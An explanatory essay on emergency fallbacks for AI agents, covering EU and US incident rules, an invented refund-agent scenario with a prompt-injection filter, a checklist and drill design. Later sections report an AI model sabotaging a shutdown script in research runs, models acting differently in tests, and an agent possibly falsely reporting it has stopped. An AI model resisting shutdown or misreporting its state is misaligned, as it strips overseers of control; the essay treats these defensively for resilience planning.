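The European Union's AI Act is unusual in legislating for the fallback itself. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This is better than only requiring an off switch, because it makes the designer responsible for the state in which the system stops. But the clause does not define a safe state. On a careless reading, a system could comply by shutting down cleanly even if that left a ward full of patients unmonitored.

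The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates the law to July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws listed in another.

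Most of the other relevant law concerns reporting. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Place | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | In a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the Act |
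| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the European deadlines and California's 24-hour rule, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives California's 15-day deadline. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on this duty, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

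New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that would reasonably lead it to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Because of the second trigger, a company cannot delay the deadline simply by not reaching a conclusion. Even so, responders who find a reassuring explanation for an alert, as OpenAI's did in June, might not think that the period has started. The 24-hour warning goes to a body such as the police and does not replace the report to the state.

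These laws cover few of the organisations that use AI. New York's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business subject to the developer requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes incident response. A reporting deadline can lead a company to notice incidents faster, but it does not require anyone to practise restoring a safeguard.

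The reports also may not help other operators prepare. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York exempts them from its public records law. The state has good reason to keep some details secret, such as an unrepaired weakness. But pilots can train on the A321's frozen sensors because investigators published what happened. The state could get much of the same benefit by publishing short anonymous accounts of which fallback a company used and which safeguards that fallback removed.

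### An invented example: the refund agent

A company that only uses AI therefore has to write most of its own emergency procedures. The following example, including all its numbers, is invented.

An online shop has an AI agent that decides whether to grant customers' refund requests and sends the money. It handles 1,200 requests an hour. A separate content filter checks every message for hidden instructions, such as "refund ten times the price" written on a photographed receipt. The shop also has 40 staff who can handle refunds by hand, but they normally investigate refunds that look fraudulent and help customers whose accounts have been stolen.

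One afternoon the filter stops working. The shop's emergency plan is a single sentence: "If the agent is unsafe, hand all refunds to staff."

Each person can process 6 refunds an hour, so 40 people can process 240. The other 960 requests that arrive each hour join a queue. After four hours, 3,840 customers are waiting, and the next person to join will wait 16 hours. The plan does not prioritize urgent requests, such as one from a customer who needs the money for that night's rent.

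The handover also takes all 40 people off fraud investigation. The shop has already lost its filter, and its fallback removes the next safeguard against the same kind of theft. Tired staff facing a growing queue will probably check each refund less carefully.

A better plan starts by separating refund payments, the dangerous step, from the rest of the agent's work. Reading a request does little harm, but paying one might do more, so the payment service should hold the agent's refunds whenever the filter fails to confirm that it has checked the message. The hold can be automatic, because a mistaken one is easy to reverse and only delays some refunds by a few minutes. It must be in the payment service rather than the agent, because a hidden instruction could make the agent ignore it.

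The shop can then divide its staff. Suppose about 100 of the 1,200 hourly requests are urgent. Twenty people can handle 120 an hour, so the other 20 can stay on fraud. A fixed rule picks out the urgent cases from customers' answers to a short form. Some customers will exaggerate, so staff need to watch whether the urgent queue is growing.

This plan makes the total backlog grow faster, by 1,080 requests an hour instead of 960, and the shop may have to apologise to thousands of people. But for most customers a late refund is an annoyance, while urgent cases get an answer and the fraud investigators can keep investigating fraud.

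### A one-page checklist

The shop could give its duty engineer the following page, which names the lost safeguard before the step that removes it.

| **Refund agent: content filter not working** | |
|---|---|
| **Cue** | The filter alarm sounds, or for one minute the filter has checked fewer messages than the agent has received. |
| **Immediate step** | Look at the payment screen. It should show AGENT PAYMENTS HELD. If it does not, press HOLD. |
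| **Confirming check** (two minutes at most) | Send the stored test message, which a working filter blocks. If it gets through or you get no answer, continue below. If the filter blocks it, compare the two message counts at their source. If they match, go to "Way back". If they do not, continue below. |
| **Safeguard lost** | Staff who move to refunds stop investigating fraud. |
| **Replacement** | Keep at least 20 people on fraud. Name one person to lead them. |
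| **Action** | Move up to 20 people to urgent refunds. Send everyone else the delay message. Do not restart the agent or delete its records. |
| **Way back** | Run the full set of test messages. If the filter handles all of them correctly, release held refunds in batches of 100, and have a person inspect the first batch. Then return all staff to fraud. |
| **Review** | After 30 minutes, the duty manager decides whether to continue. If the filter failed under a flood of messages, call the security team now. |

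The confirming check is needed because the alarm and the filter can fail separately, and someone who sees only the alarm screen can easily mistake a failed alarm for a failed filter. The test message provides independent evidence about the filter, but a filter could block it and still miss other messages. The page therefore also uses the counts and requires a larger set of tests before payments resume.

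The batches prevent another cascade. After two hours, 2,160 requests are waiting. If the agent sent them all at once to a filter that normally checks 20 a minute, the filter might well be overloaded, as Amazon's database was.

Nobody can be sure the checklist works until somebody has used it. For example, two minutes may be too short for the check, or the test message may be in a folder that the duty engineer cannot open.

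### Designing a drill

Technology companies have long broken their own systems on purpose to test them. Since 2006 Google has run company-wide disaster tests, in which engineers cause real failures or pretend that an office can't be reached. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described it in a 2012 article. The tests cover people and business processes as well as machines, and check whether anyone can take over from colleagues who are suddenly unreachable.

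Netflix developed a related practice called *chaos engineering*. Its best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, switches off working servers at random during office hours, when engineers are there to respond. In an experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many customers can start a film, and predict that it will stay steady. They introduce a fault for a small share of the traffic, compare that share with an untouched one, and stop if the harm spreads.

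Chaos engineering mainly tests whether software can handle failures without human help, so it suits the refund agent's automatic hold. Google's tests are a better model for finding out what the duty engineer and the 40 staff do next. In both kinds of test, the shop should keep the filter on real payments. It can test with invented customers and accounts that move no money.

**Drills should build up to surprise.** The first session can be an announced walk through the checklist, with someone pressing each real button on a copy of the system. Later drills should come at varied times, including nights and weekends. Staff should know that these drills will happen but not when, because pilots in the simulator experiments handled expected emergencies much better than surprising ones.

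**Vary the fault behind the cues.** If every alarm means a dead filter, staff will learn to press HOLD and move people without checking. The person running the drill could choose among these versions:

| What has failed | What staff see | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The filter has crashed | A loud alarm | Hold payments and divide the staff |
| Only the alarm screen has failed | The same loud alarm | Hold, check, then release payments within minutes |
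| A faulty update makes the filter approve everything | No alarm, but the filter has blocked nothing for an hour | Hold payments, although every screen is green |
| An attacker is flooding the filter | An alarm and a surge of new customers | Hold, keep the records and call the security team |

The first two look identical until somebody runs the check, and they need different responses. The silent version is probably the hardest. The cues on the page don't cover it because the filter is still checking every message, so somebody has to wonder why it has stopped finding anything. If nobody does, the shop should add an automatic alarm that goes off when the filter has blocked nothing for a long stretch.

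**Drills should let the fallback cause a second failure.** In some drills, this should be the loss named on the page. For example, a customer reports a stolen account ten minutes after the staff have moved, to test whether anyone answers. In others, it should be a loss the page does not mention. The hold might interrupt the agent after it has sent some refunds but before it has recorded them, so staff working through the urgent queue see no record and pay those customers again. Nobody can add this problem to the checklist until a drill or a real failure reveals it, and finding it in a drill does less harm.

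A drill could measure three things separately. *Recognition time* runs from the start of the fault until somebody correctly names the function that has failed. If the automatic hold did not work, each minute of delay would let 20 unchecked requests through. *Wrong actions* include releasing payments before the filter passes its tests, moving all 40 people, and keeping payments on hold after the check has shown a false alarm. *Restoration time* ends only when the filter, payments and fraud investigation are all working and somebody has tested each of them. It doesn't end when the alarm stops, because the investigators may still be on the wrong queue.

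The shop should score real faults and false alarms separately. A team that always holds payments and never releases them would get full marks on real faults but do badly on false alarms. Without the false-alarm score, a drill could reward hesitation or overreaction and still look like a success.

Even a shop that runs a drill every month will have only 12 results after a year. If staff respond correctly in 10 of them, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The errors themselves are more informative, because a single drill in which staff pay customers twice shows that they can make that mistake.

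An unannounced drill can hide a real emergency, because people may assume that a real alarm is part of the drill. Everyone should therefore treat an alarm as real until a named controller ends the exercise. The controller needs a separate view of the live system and a phrase that stops the drill at once.

### Where the comparison with cockpits and control rooms fails

Pilots and reactor crews train on machines that differ from an AI agent in ways that affect both checklists and drills.

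An A320 behaves much the same from year to year, so thousands of crews can use the same procedure. The shop might change its agent's instructions on Monday, its filter on Wednesday and its model a month later, and any of these changes could make last month's drill misleading. The shop can automate the parts of the drill that need no people, such as checking that the hold stops a payment and that the filter blocks the test messages, and run them after every change. It can save the full drill for changes to the fallback or anything it depends on. Checklists also last longer if they protect a function, such as "no payment without a check", rather than refer to the quirks of one model.

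Speed is harder to deal with. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the most serious levels, AI systems may act faster than people can respond. The shop's agent is relatively slow, at 20 refunds a minute, but a trading agent could take thousands of actions before anyone has found the checklist. The first step then has to be automatic. People can also use a spending limit to decide how much time they have, because without one nobody can say how much a delay will cost. If the payment service lets the agent pay out at most $1,000 a minute, and the duty engineer takes ten minutes to recognise a fault that the automatic hold has missed, the shop loses at most $10,000.

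Automatic steps can also remove safeguards. They are safest when they restrict one action, are easy to reverse and leave monitoring on. When a step is hard to reverse, such as shutting down power supplies, Gruetzemacher's preference for human authorisation is usually right, even though it slows the response.

More unusually, an AI system may resist the intervention. The software on the 737 MAX kept pushing the nose down, but it did not try to bypass the cutout switches. In experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 initial runs so it could finish its task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that clearer instructions to prioritise the shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model.

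These were 2025 models in an artificial setting, and they were able to change the script. The result is a good reason to put the controls out of the agent's reach, though it does not mean that a refund agent will resist being paused. The payment service can reject the agent's requests whether or not the agent cooperates, and staff can confirm the hold from the bank's records without asking the agent. Drills should include a case where the agent reports that it has stopped but the payments continue.

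The company should also keep detailed records of its drills out of any data used to train the agent. Training reinforced unwanted behaviour in some of OpenAI's agents. It seems possible that a model trained on many rehearsed shutdowns could learn to recognise them, though nobody has shown this for drills.

Most AI deployments have no validated simulator, whereas engineers check flight simulators against measurements from real aircraft. The obvious substitute is a copy of the agent. A copy is better than a flight simulator in one respect, because it can run exactly the same model, instructions and filter as the original.

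The rest of the surroundings are harder to copy, because real customers react to delays and other companies' payment systems have their own faults. OpenAI found with its own agents that differences in the setup can matter a great deal. Somani and colleagues warn that models may operate differently in testing environments. A copy's good behavior in a drill is therefore only moderate evidence of how the original would behave.

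The shop can improve on this by giving the copy last week's requests, with customers' details removed, and comparing its decisions with the live agent's. If the live agent granted 80% of the refunds and the copy grants 60%, something in the copy is wrong, and the shop should find it before relying on the copy in a drill. Once their decisions match on ordinary requests, the shop can rehearse failures on the copy, then repeat the harmless parts on a small share of live traffic.

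Drills for large-scale containment can't build up to a full test, because nobody will switch off a country's electricity to test a plan for containing a rogue AI system. Officials can discuss the decision in a tabletop exercise and test some of the parts, such as whether hospital generators start under full load and whether ministers can reach each other when the phone network is down. But they would carry out the full shutdown for the first time in a real emergency.
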